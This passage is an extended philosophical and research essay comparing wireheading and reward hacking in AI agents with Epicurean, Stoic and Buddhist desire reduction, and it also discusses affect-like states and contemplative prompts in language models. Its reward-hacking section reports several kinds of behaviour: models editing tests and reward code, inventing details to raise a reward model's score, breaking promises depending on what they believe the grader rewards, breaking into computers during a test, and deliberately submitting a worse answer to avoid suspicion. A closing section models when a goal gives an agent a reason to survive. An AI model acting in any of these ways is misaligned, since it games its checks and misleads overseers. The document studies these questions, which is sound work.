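Hibbard thinks the mistake is to define utility by what the agent observes. He wants the agent to build a model of the world from its observations and compute its utility from the model. He gives the example of his own dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. Since he cares about the dogs and not about how things look to him, he has no reason to want a false picture of them. If he watches a film in the evening, it changes his ideas about a make-believe world but doesn't affect what he believes about the dogs.

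In his first formal example, three switches go through a fixed cycle of seven patterns, but at each step one switch has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent sees two switches and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. If it did, it would have to guess by assuming that the cycle had continued normally, and after about 69 steps there would be an even chance that at least one error had occurred. Its guesses would get worse and it would expect fewer points, so it leaves its observations alone (Proposition 3). It does so for much the same reason as the knowledge-seeker, though it uses knowledge only as a means to score points.

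Hibbard acknowledges limits to this method. He shows that it works in examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to observe the world, so it would lose this reason to avoid the box. The designer also has to specify what is valuable before knowing how the agent will represent the world. For example, an instruction to keep John Smith healthy works only if the agent's model comes to contain something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health.

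An agent might also interfere with the people who supply its standards. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) calls this problem "corrupting the reward generator". A machine told to do what people value could change the people until they were easy to please. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. Arneson could apply a similar rule to the pill that would make him love sermons and television, and reject it by judging his life after the pill by his current values.

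In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accept that a utility function over states of the world can keep a chess agent trying to win rather than tampering with its reward signal, since the function can assign 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones. But they point out that such a function is hard to write for a goal like making humans happy, and harder still if the agent is a neural network whose representation of the world its designers can't interpret.

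They also show that computing utility from the state of the world doesn't always prevent wireheading, because the agent's own sensors are part of the world. For example, a utility function could score a state by the reward sensor's reading in that state. An agent with this function might have a perfectly accurate model, know that it had jammed its sensor at 1, and regard that as the best possible outcome.

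To exclude such cases, Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into the part that describes how the agent has distorted its reward signal and everything else, which they call the "inner state". They prove that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to distort the signal (Theorem 22). "Inner state" here refers not to the agent's mood but to a state of affairs as the agent's model represents it, including the position of the pieces in the chess example.

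The theorem may not cover inner-state goals in the sense used here. Suppose an agent's utility is how calm it is, and calm consists in a certain reading of one of its own registers. Hibbard's remedy of basing utility on an accurate model protects goals about dogs and chess, but it won't stop this agent from writing to the register, because the model will then correctly represent the agent as calm.

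Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what is valuable. This gives the agent a new incentive to manipulate that evidence. Suppose a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and can also set its own reward sensor. It believes there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1, as its designer intends, and a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and set the sensor to 1. It would then treat the reading as proof that losing was worth 1 all along, so it values the plan at 1. People do something similar when they decide that they never wanted the job they failed to get.

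Everitt and Hutter therefore allow the agent to take only actions that it expects, on average, to leave its beliefs about what is valuable unchanged. For example, it may look in the fridge for milk, but it may not hold a picture of milk in front of its eyes. Under this rule, losing is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, which is less than 0, so the agent tries not to lose. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose to delude itself, while under most settings the restricted agent had only undeluded states to choose from.

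The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It requires the agent's beliefs about rewards to agree with its beliefs about values whenever its sensors work properly. Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Ring and Orseau wrote down the goals of their agents. Developers train a modern language model instead of specifying its goal directly. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which rewards change the model's parameters. Whether the model comes to want reward is a separate question.

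Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't assume an agent trained with rewards will try to produce the reward signal itself. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that were active in the robot just before, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it. The robot may later learn about the button and realise that pressing it would make it more inclined to press it again. But it has never pressed the button, so training hasn't strengthened that choice or given the robot any reason to care about it. Olds and Milner's rats, likewise, began to work for the current only after they had felt it. Someone who knows that Parfit's drug would make them want more of it can calmly decline it for the same reason.

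In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of system, one that learns a model of the world and plans with it. He thinks human brains work roughly this way. He describes such a system as an agent with desires and a small demon that edits them. The agent makes all the plans, and the demon sees only how much the agent desired what just happened and how much reward arrived. If the agent had 10 points of desire for something that brings a reward of −5, the demon reduces the agent's desire for whatever it was thinking about at the time.

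The demon is too simple to know what reward is for, so it makes the agent want whatever the agent was thinking about when reward arrived, such as candy or friendship. If the agent was thinking about the reward signal itself, it may come to want that too. Byrnes calls this a weak wireheading drive if the agent also wants other things, and a strong one if it wants nothing else. He expects the drive would usually be weak, as it is in most people, who like feeling good but also care about their children.

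One of his reasons is that the demon acts only on surprises. A child learns that candy is rewarding long before learning that candy causes certain signals in the brain. By the time the child knows about the signals, the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so the reward is no longer a surprise that could make the child want the signals.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne defend the opposite expectation in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well things are going in the world, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. During training, the agent can't tell whether reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. If it plans to get as much reward as possible, it has good reason to test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on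 it up to the camera. The test shows that reward depends on the number the camera sees, so from then on the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

This argument is persuasive for an agent that already plans to maximise its future reward, but Turner and Byrnes doubt that training will produce such an agent. Training might still produce something similar under a weaker assumption. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can do well on almost any task by working out what will score highly with the automated process that scores its answers, which they call the "grader". If so, training on many different tasks could favour attention to the grader, even in a model that didn't attend to it at first.

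### Reward hacking in trained models

People use "reward hacking" for several kinds of behaviour that imply different things about a system's goals. A chess program games its task if it wins by making pointless moves until its opponent's clock runs out. It alters a signal if it edits the file that records its wins. It values an inner state if it wants to be in the state that a recorded win produces, for that state's own sake. A program might run out the clock or edit the file only because its training made those actions more likely, without valuing any inner state.

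Evidence of gaming is plentiful. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second program that predicts how good people would find an answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that between 41% and 66% of the resulting rise in the reward model's score reflected no real improvement in quality. Neither of the two reward models they used checked facts. One rewarded confident details, and in at least 97% of tests the language models it trained invented details about things that don't exist. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and its language models learned to deflect factual questions. Because the first reward model rewarded invented details, a language model could learn to invent them without knowing that a reward model exists, as Turner's argument would suggest.

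Researchers have also seen models alter the signal. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reported that recent models had tried to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, among other methods. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, deliberately rewarded two models for any code that passed automatic tests, however they got it to pass. Højmark and colleagues report that both learned to edit the test files. In an earlier experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in only 45 of 32,768 trials.

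A model that edits a test file may have picked up a narrow trick, or it may care more generally about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to tell these apart by changing what models believe. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In the documents for some copies, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Other copies got documents with these two preferences swapped. Each copy then got a programming job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

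They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in trivial programming style choices, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When they set the style preferences of users, leadership and an imaginary European law against each other, these did not gain influence in the same way. One of Redwood's reward hackers was also far more sensitive to the grader than the model it came from. On one question of style, its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference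 was 86 percentage points, up from 33. In the other reward hacker, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, but they still count against the idea that reward only shapes a model from outside. Højmark and colleagues collect other evidence against this idea. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's own writing mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of a grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward in training.

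None of this refutes Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal, but at least some models learn to represent the process that scores them and to act on what they expect it to reward. METR's August 2026 report on agents that broke into another company's computers during a test also suggested that the agents' main goal was to understand how the scorer worked.

Caring about a grader is still different from valuing an inner state. A grader's mark depends on something outside the model, so by the definitions used here a model that wants a high mark has a world-directed goal, though one about a very small part of the world. It could achieve the goal by tampering with the grader, but not by ceasing to care about marks or by wrongly believing that it had done well. The model may also want the mark only as a means, for instance to avoid retraining. Højmark and colleagues use a definition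 of reward-seeking that deliberately covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for something else, since both act alike during grading.

Anthropic has described a case in which Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker would have taken the perfect score of 1 unless it expected suspicion to reduce its later reward.

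### Pleasure and pain in language models

Researchers need to offer a model an inner state to find out whether the model values it. Keeling and colleagues (2024) did this through verbal descriptions in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They told language models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. In some versions, they said the option with the most points would cause pain, and in others, they said an option with fewer points would bring pleasure. They varied the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure.

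Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave up points in at least one version of the game once the stated intensity passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was, and tended to prefer points to pleasure however great it was. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that most of the models were more averse to pain than attracted to pleasure. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but not to get pleasure.

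The difficulty is that nothing in the game causes pain. The prompts included the word "excruciating", and the models had learned from human writing how people respond to such pain. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examines whether models only appear to care because of such cues, or whether they have internal variables for pain and pleasure that determine their choices.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three recent studies that claim to have found "functional" versions of pleasant and unpleasant states in AI models. These states play the same role as human feelings, whether or not the model experiences anything. In one study, researchers at Anthropic recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity while it read stories about 171 emotions. The main way the resulting patterns differed correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). Strengthening the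 pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail people and to cheat on tasks.

But the researchers found no important difference between the patterns for the assistant's own emotions and those for the emotions of a user or a character in a story. A novelist has to represent despair to write a desperate character, but doesn't have to feel it. Williams argues more generally that existing tests don't distinguish pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments or role-play.

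In another study, Ren and colleagues inserted two past conversations into a model's context and asked which had made it happier. Across 42 models, these choices had an average correlation of 0.47 with the models' ratings of their own happiness. This suggests the models were fairly consistent, but a model could also answer consistently by judging which conversation would make a person happier.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested seven open models without asking them about feelings. They extracted a pattern of activity from each model by comparing its responses to passages about contentment, absorption, relief and serenity with its responses to passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. Each model then wrote several short descriptions of two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. While the model processed one of the zones, they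 added the pattern, in positive or negative form, to its activity. They then removed the pattern and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

The models tended to choose a zone that Berg and Kaiser had paired with the positive pattern and to avoid one they had paired with the negative pattern. Five of the seven models clearly did this even when the visible text was identical in every condition and only what the model had stored while processing it differed, so those five can't have been reacting only to gloomy or cheerful words. Berg and Kaiser followed the effect through training in one model family, where it was nearly absent at first and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on which of two answers people prefer.

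However, the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it extended to the models' predictions about where someone who had never been to either zone would go. The models seem to have stored something like "Zone K7 is bad" rather than "I felt bad in Zone K7", much as someone who reads a terrible review of a hotel will avoid it without having stayed there.

Berg and Kaiser then gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a chance to do what the rats did. They told it that they were applying an "adjustment" to its internals, without saying what it was, and let it write something under the adjustment. They later gave it tools to apply or remove the adjustment. The model did not apply the positive pattern more often than it did when there had been no real adjustment. But it regularly removed the negative pattern, more often when the pattern was stronger, and significantly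 more often than it removed random patterns of the same size.

A reward-seeker like Ring and Orseau's would have turned the positive pattern up as far as it could. OLMo-2-32B behaved more like Epicurus, who wanted to be free of disturbance and saw no point in adding pleasures after that. But this is only one model, and it could read what it had written during the adjustment. It may have removed the negative pattern to correct writing that looked wrong rather than to relieve distress.

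## Whether contemplative desire reduction is a form of wireheading

A monk whose craving has ended and a program that feeds itself perfect rewards both achieve their goals without changing much outside themselves. Whether the monk is wireheading depends partly on how broadly we use the word. In the narrow sense used so far, Pythocles would not be wireheading if he took Epicurus's advice, because he would change his desires rather than the satisfaction signal.

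*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) uses "wireheading" more broadly, to mean deliberately editing an agent's motivations or representations to make its goals easier to attain. Epicurus's advice counts as wireheading under that definition.

Herd and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wireheading. In motivation hacking, an agent changes what motivates it. In representation hacking, it changes how it represents the world, so that more of what it sees counts as success. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate some because that is easier than looking after real ones. They count Buddhism as representation hacking because it teaches people to reinterpret the meaning and value of what happens, and they think it probably involves motivation hacking too. This is a brief aside in a chapter about AI design, and they don't discuss any Buddhist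 text.

### What the monk and the wirehead have in common

Suppose a Roman wants to be consul so that he can repair the aqueducts, but someone else gets the post. He could practise Epictetus's exercises until he no longer minded, or, if the technology existed, a surgeon could give him an electrode that made him feel as if he had won. Either would end his distress without repairing the aqueducts.

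In *Peanut Butter*, Jacob Falkovich interviews deluks917, who meditates for about half an hour a day and says that authentic Buddhism is "basically a guide to wireheading". He explains that someone who follows it strictly sits and meditates all day, eats one bowl of rice, and has simply found a way to be very happy. He thinks Buddhists are right about suffering and desire, so he doesn't mean the comparison as an insult. Falkovich suggests that wireheading might be better than Buddhism. He expects nirvana to be a steady state that is better than being dead, while wireheading could keep him permanently as happy as he is at his best moments. deluks917 replies that being an enlightened monk is very enjoyable on a deep level.

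When Falkovich asks deluks917 whether he would use a wireheading device, deluks917 says he doesn't think so, and that this is why he isn't very interested in reaching nirvana. He worries a lot about AI destroying the world, and the worry makes him suffer, but he thinks his caring about the problem probably reduces suffering overall. Like Anna, he has a goal about the world that his own peace of mind would not achieve.

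Herd and colleagues imagine a similar implant that makes every moment feel profound, beautiful and extremely pleasant, and that switches off long enough for its owner to meet his physical needs. As with the chess program, an agent that adds up its future rewards should accept the implant, while one that judges it by its present goals should refuse.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the three kinds of training with several shortcuts, including that of Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

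| Case | What changes | Does the change depend on true beliefs? | Does the agent still respond to the world? | Can it have enough? | Would its earlier self approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurean training | Beliefs about what one needs, then desires | Yes, but only as a means to calm | Yes, to meet needs and help friends | Yes, when pain and fear have gone | Usually, since the person chose to train |
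| Stoic training | Judgments about what is good, then desires | Yes, judging correctly is part of the goal | Yes, through duties and sensible choices | Yes, when virtue is complete | Usually, though some exercises seem harsh |
| Early Buddhist training | Attention and beliefs about the self, then craving | Yes, the goal requires insight | Yes, though monks give up many ordinary pursuits | Yes, when craving has ended | Usually, though some people don't want to change so much |
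| The fox's sour grapes | Belief and desire, without the fox noticing | No, the grapes may be sweet | Yes | Yes, as long as he wants only what he can reach | He never considers it |
| Arneson's pill | Desires | No | Yes, to find sermons and television | Yes, the new desires are easy to satisfy | No, because he cares about Sam |
| Chess program that adopts "return 1" | The evaluator | Only about what the command does | Its score no longer depends on the world | Yes, every outcome scores the maximum | Not by its original utility function |
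| Reward-seeker with a delusion box | The signal | Only about how the box works | Only where the world affects its rewards | No, it always wants the next reward too | Yes, it wanted reward all along |
| Rat with an electrode | The signal | No | Very little, when it neglects food | Apparently not | Unknown |

The earlier self's approval can't distinguish contemplative training from wireheading, because the reward-seeker also approves of using the box, which serves the goal it already had. Continuing to respond to the world isn't enough to distinguish them either. Arneson would still respond energetically after taking the pill, but in order to find sermons. Needing nothing more also fails as a test, since the chess program needs nothing more once it has rewritten its goal.

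The column about true beliefs better distinguishes contemplative training from the shortcuts. All three schools claim that their training works by helping people see things as they are, while each shortcut only requires the agent to be right about how that shortcut works.

### Correcting a mistake

Whether a person loses something by dropping a desire depends on why they had it. If the Roman wanted to be consul only as a means to happiness, and he learns that the office wouldn't make him happy, he can drop the desire without giving up anything he ultimately wanted. But if he wanted the aqueducts repaired for the sake of the people who drink from them, dropping the desire leaves his goal unachieved, just as the electrode would.

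Training also differs from an electrode because its effect depends on what the person believes. A Stoic who became convinced that losing an election really was a disaster would be upset again, while an electrode would keep working whatever he believed. A commenter on Falkovich's interview defends Buddhism on related grounds, arguing that meditation is also practice in seeing parts of reality clearly.

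This defence succeeds only as far as the beliefs are true. A man can check whether getting rich has made him less afraid, and a meditator can watch an unpleasant feeling end. The Stoic claim that the death of one's child is not bad is much harder to accept. If that claim is false, a father who has trained himself to believe it is more like the man who arranges to receive flattering bank statements, even if he trained sincerely for years. So people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about whether a Stoic is seeing clearly or hacking his representations, and knowing more about how the training works won't settle that disagreement.

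Even if all the beliefs are true, the schools differ in how much the truth matters to them. Suppose each were offered the implant that Herd and colleagues describe. A Stoic should refuse it, because feeling wonderful would not make him a better judge of what is good. An early Buddhist should refuse it for the reason the Buddha left his two teachers, that a very peaceful state can leave craving in place. Epicurus would find it harder to refuse, because a reliable implant might come close to giving him the freedom from fear that he thought profligate pleasures failed to bring. He could object that it might break down, or that its owner would be afraid of losing it, but these objections concern the device rather than the state it produces. Of the three, Epicurean training is the closest to wireheading, because its goal is a state that false beliefs could in principle produce.

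### Craving as the shortcut

Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays explaining meditation in terms of how the mind works, thinks that craving, rather than its reduction, resembles wireheading. He also thinks that people who weaken their craving become better able to act in the world.

His example is a man with a toothache who needs to see a dentist. If the man wants healthy teeth and as little pain as possible, he can compare an unpleasant hour at the dentist with months of toothache, and go. But if he craves comfort, even imagining the appointment is unpleasant, so his mind moves to something else. He feels better at once, but his tooth gets worse. He has improved his feelings by controlling what he thinks about, which corresponds to acting on his information in the 10-and-6 case.

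Sotala describes human motivation as having two layers. The lower one contains a person's values, and pleasant and unpleasant feelings are mostly signals of how well things are going by those values. The second layer, craving, is a drive to get more of the pleasant signals and fewer of the unpleasant ones. It tends to be so strong that people don't notice their other motives. If this is right, a person who gives up craving still has goals but no longer treats the signal as the goal, which is also how designers of AI systems want their machines to behave.

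A commenter on Sotala's essay asked why, if wanting pleasure is a wireheading-like impulse, wanting to affect the world isn't one too, and why the desire to avoid death isn't a craving. Someone who can distance himself from the pain in his tooth could presumably distance himself from the tooth as well. The commenter's only ultimate reason for valuing his health was that being ill feels bad to him. An enlightened person, to whom everything feels fine, could not give that reason, so the commenter suspected that such a person would have no reason to do anything.

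Sotala replied that no object of desire is a craving in itself. Craving can make a person want to save the world or avoid death, but a person can also want either for other reasons. The difference appears mainly in how they react to obstacles. When craving goes, the other values remain. Sotala admitted that he had no complete theory of what those values are. He also accepted that people who weaken their craving sometimes get bad results, at least in what they achieve.

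The commenter's conclusion would follow if every reason eventually came down to how things feel to the person who has it. Anna is a counterexample, because she would still have her reason for wanting her friend to recover if her distress were taken away. But Sotala's reply doesn't guarantee that training always removes only craving. A meditator who becomes calm about his teeth and then misses his dental appointment has lost more than a signal. If he flosses, keeps his appointments and no longer dreads them, Sotala's description fits him well. We would have to observe which of these happens, and the answer may vary with the person and the method.

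### Sour grapes and planned character

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguished two ways people come to want what they can have. In adaptive preference formation, a process they don't notice changes their desires. The fox in the fable would lose some of his comfort if he knew why he had come to think less of the grapes he couldn't reach. In character planning, people deliberately shape their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists do. Elster thought the unnoticed process usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have, and often goes too far. The fox decides that the grapes are disgusting, when he could have decided that he can live without them. Elster thought a planner is more likely to learn to enjoy what he has.

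Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning by asking what happens when the old options return. If the grapes look delicious to the fox again once someone puts a ladder against the vine, he had only adapted. If a man has learned from experience that he doesn't need a banquet, inheriting money shouldn't make him need one again. Epicurus's pupils would pass this test if they enjoyed the banquet and went back to bread the next day without regret.

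One objection is that planning one's character is less free than it looks. Epictetus had been a slave, and a slave has obvious reasons to be drawn to the view that external things don't matter. People often start planning their characters just after they discover that something is out of reach. But a belief with a suspicious origin can still be true, so the better question is whether the planner would keep it after thinking about where it came from, which the fox in the sour grapes fable couldn't do.

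Elster's distinction is a better reply to the charge of self-deception than to the charge of wireheading, because a deliberate change can still abandon something the person had good reason to care about. The reward-seeker with the delusion box plans everything it does and does not deceive itself, and Arneson could take his pill after a year of careful thought.

### The inner citadel

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin objected to a similar retreat in politics. In his example, a tyrant threatens a man's property and friends, so the man trains himself not to care about them and withdraws into an "inner citadel" where nobody can reach him. Berlin compared this to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. If the man trains himself to want nothing that requires a leg, he won't miss it, but nobody would say he had been cured.

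In a later introduction to the essay, Berlin added that if being free meant having no frustrated desires, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want whatever he allowed. He denied that ascetics had become more free, but not that they might gain serenity or strength of character.

An Epicurean can accept all of this, since he sought calm and didn't claim to have widened his choices. A Stoic does talk about freedom, and his best reply is that retreating to the citadel can make a person more able to act. Epictetus says that a tyrant can chain his leg but can't overpower his will, and a person who believes that is hard to threaten. The woman who sent food to Gratilla could do so because she didn't mind what Domitian might take from her. If she had been more attached to her property, she probably wouldn't have sent it. Her training gave her more choices, unlike the conditioning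 of Berlin's subject, which leaves him with fewer.

The reply works only for people who keep some aims beyond their own inner states. Falkovich makes a practical version of Berlin's complaint. People used to be sick, hungry and cold, and they invented antibiotics, peanut butter and warm jackets, which also help people who don't meditate. Anna's serenity won't treat a friend who needs a specialist. But Falkovich doesn't think technology can solve everything. He concludes that some suffering is an illusion to dispel, some is a problem to solve, and some is necessary for achieving anything great, and he leaves readers to work out which is which.

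### Contemplative prompts for language models

Some researchers recommend contemplative training, or an imitation of it, for AI systems. In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose building AI around four mainly Buddhist principles. Mindfulness would help a system notice harmful subgoals as they form. Emptiness, the teaching that nothing has a fixed essence, would keep it from treating any goal as absolute. Non-duality would weaken the boundary it draws between itself and others, and boundless care would make it want to relieve suffering everywhere.

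They express emptiness mathematically using active inference, a theory that treats an agent's goals as a kind of prior expectation. In their formula, the agent's confidence in a state *s* after it observes *o* works out as proportional to:

p(o | s) × p(s)^α

Here p(s) is how strongly the agent expected *s* beforehand, p(o | s) is how well *s* explains the observation, and α sets how much the prior expectation counts. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that its instructions are right, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if they are wrong. With α at 1, its confidence falls to 75%. With α at 0.5, it falls to 50%, so the agent is more willing to reconsider.

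The commenter's challenge to Sotala applies here too. A lower α makes the agent hold every prior it covers less firmly, so the agent would be less committed to relieving suffering as well as to making paperclips. Boundless care has to supply the commitment that emptiness might remove. The prompts contain the same tension, since they instruct a model to hold its objectives "lightly" and also to make relieving suffering its foundational criterion.

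Laukkonen and colleagues discuss ways to train such principles into a model, but their experiments used prompts. They gave GPT-4o 100 potentially harmful requests, with or without instructions to reflect on one or more of the principles. One request was for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character. The answer without the instructions included some advice on how to do it, while the answer with them suggested respectful dialogue. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 100.

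| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Reflecting on one's assumptions | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

Every prompt except emptiness produced a statistically significant improvement over the request alone. Emptiness is the principle most directly about letting go of goals, so the result gives little support to the idea that letting go caused the improvements.

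The grader was also GPT-4o, and its marking scheme gave 40% of the marks for depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance. If the grader applied those weights, an average rise of 38 points on these three criteria would explain the whole difference between the lowest and highest scores, even if no answer had become less harmful. The combined prompt told the model to be compassionate, so its tone very likely improved.

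Laukkonen and colleagues also report that contemplative prompts greatly increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an effect size of more than 7 standard deviations. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the blog post *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, the developer Shimo tried something similar with three other models and found effects of 1.11, 0.32 and 0.18. Shimo ran each model only once under each condition, so the exact figures are unreliable.

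In one of Shimo's games, the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, normally cooperated in 5% of rounds with an opponent that always betrayed it. With the contemplative prompt, it cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds and lost by 96 points to 1. It also cooperated in every round with an opponent that chose at random. The prompt seems to have made this model respond less to what was happening in the game, which isn't what Sotala means by seeing clearly. Nor is it evidence that the model had stopped wanting to win, since it may have followed the prompt while wanting to win as much as before.

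A larger follow-up distinguishes between some of these possibilities. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a 171-word contemplative prompt to eight models from six laboratories. In questionnaires designed for people, the models then described the world as safer and more alive. They were also more likely to say that truth is relative and less likely to call achievement the purpose of life. The biggest shifts were towards the outlook expressed in the prompt, so the answers may reflect the prompt rather than a change in values.

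The prompt also sharply increased the share of harmful scientific requests that the models answered safely. So did a prompt with no contemplative content, "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes." The tax prompt apparently worked by making the models refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The contemplative prompt raised refusals of harmless questions only slightly. This is better evidence than the earlier scores that the contemplative prompt improves judgment, because a model can't do well on both tests just by refusing.

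The safety tests are not evidence about desires, because neither gave a model something to want and then checked whether it had stopped wanting it. A prompt also doesn't change a model's parameters, so any dispositions it learned in training remain after the prompt is removed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say a model believes something if treating it as believing that helps to predict its behaviour, and they leave open whether these are beliefs in the full human sense. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against attributing human-like desires to language models, and note that reasoning which sounds introspective may only be a simulation. In *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026) are building software to compare such prompts across many models, but that part of the work is unfinished.

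Lopez-Sola and colleagues also let copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages with no task. Four of the seven models drifted into spiritual or meditative language and stayed there, a pattern Anthropic had earlier named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. This sounds more like wireheading than anything the prompts produced. But when the researchers placed these conversations before new requests, the models gave more safe answers than before and did not refuse harmless questions more often. A rat that ignores its food for the current behaves differently, though the rat could choose between food and the bar, while the models could not continue the conversation instead of answering.

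## When a goal of inner peace gives a reason to survive, and when it does not

Whether an agent still has a reason to stay alive after reaching the inner state it wanted depends partly on whether its goal was to reach that state or to spend as much time in it as possible. Someone who wants as many peaceful days as possible has to be alive for them, but if they only wanted to find peace and have found it, living another year does nothing more for that goal.

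The answer also depends on whether not existing would satisfy the goal. An agent that no longer exists has no distress, so if its only goal is to avoid distress, that goal alone gives it no reason to survive.

### Three goals in one formula

An invented example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an agent gets satisfaction *s* in each period it is alive. Between one period and the next there is a probability *h*, the hazard, that something destroys it. As before, γ discounts later periods, and not existing counts as 0. The value of staying alive, *V*, is this period's satisfaction plus the discounted value of being in the same position next period, if the agent survives:

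V = s + γ(1 − h)V

Solving for *V* gives:

V = s/(1 − γ(1 − h))

The table shows *V* for three goals when γ is 0.99. For all of them, ending at once scores 0.

| Goal | Score per period | V if h = 0.02 | V if h = 0.01 | V if h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To accumulate satisfaction | 1 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 100 |
| To avoid distress, when some always remains | −0.1 | −3.4 | −5.0 | −10 |
| To avoid distress, when none remains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

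The agent that accumulates satisfaction has a strong reason to survive, because halving its hazard from 2% to 1% is worth almost 17 periods of full satisfaction. The strength of that reason depends on the agent's patience. If γ were 0.5, removing the 2% hazard altogether would raise *V* only from 1.96 to 2, so a contented agent that cares mostly about the present has little reason to look after itself.

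An agent that only loses points for distress, and always has some distress, scores lower the longer it lives. If it has no distress, it scores 0 however long it lives, so survival makes no difference to its score.

People differ from the agents in these results, which have a single goal and the same score in every period. People's distress usually changes, and they often expect it to last longer than it does. If the score also counts good periods, ten periods at −0.1 followed by 0.05 in every later period are worth about +0.36 at a hazard of 2%, so a modest improvement outweighs the bad stretch. Most people also care about things besides their own state of mind. Anna, for example, wants to phone the specialist on Tuesday, and she has to be alive to do that, however she feels.

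Small changes can turn the indifference in the bottom row into a preference. If an agent that counts only distress is calm now but expects an average of 0.01 units of distress per future period, its *V* at a hazard of 2% is about −0.34, and it prefers not to continue. If it instead counts calm as very slightly good, at +0.01 per period, its *V* is about +0.34, and it prefers to survive.

### A reward-seeker that can lose its code

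Ring and Orseau reached a similar result for the reward-seeker that uses a delusion box to give itself a reward of 1. At first, nothing in their model could harm this agent. They then made it mortal by allowing the environment to read and rewrite its code. They compared it with a survival agent, which scores 1 whenever its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

According to Statement 6, the best possible reward-seeker behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent in one special case, where the only possible change to the agent's code is replacement by a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. In this case, the agent can still see its true reward alongside the false one even when it uses the box, and it knows from the start how its environment works.

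The agent sets the box to give a reward of 1 while its original code is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton has taken over. The survival agent also scores 1 exactly when the code is intact. Since both agents look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

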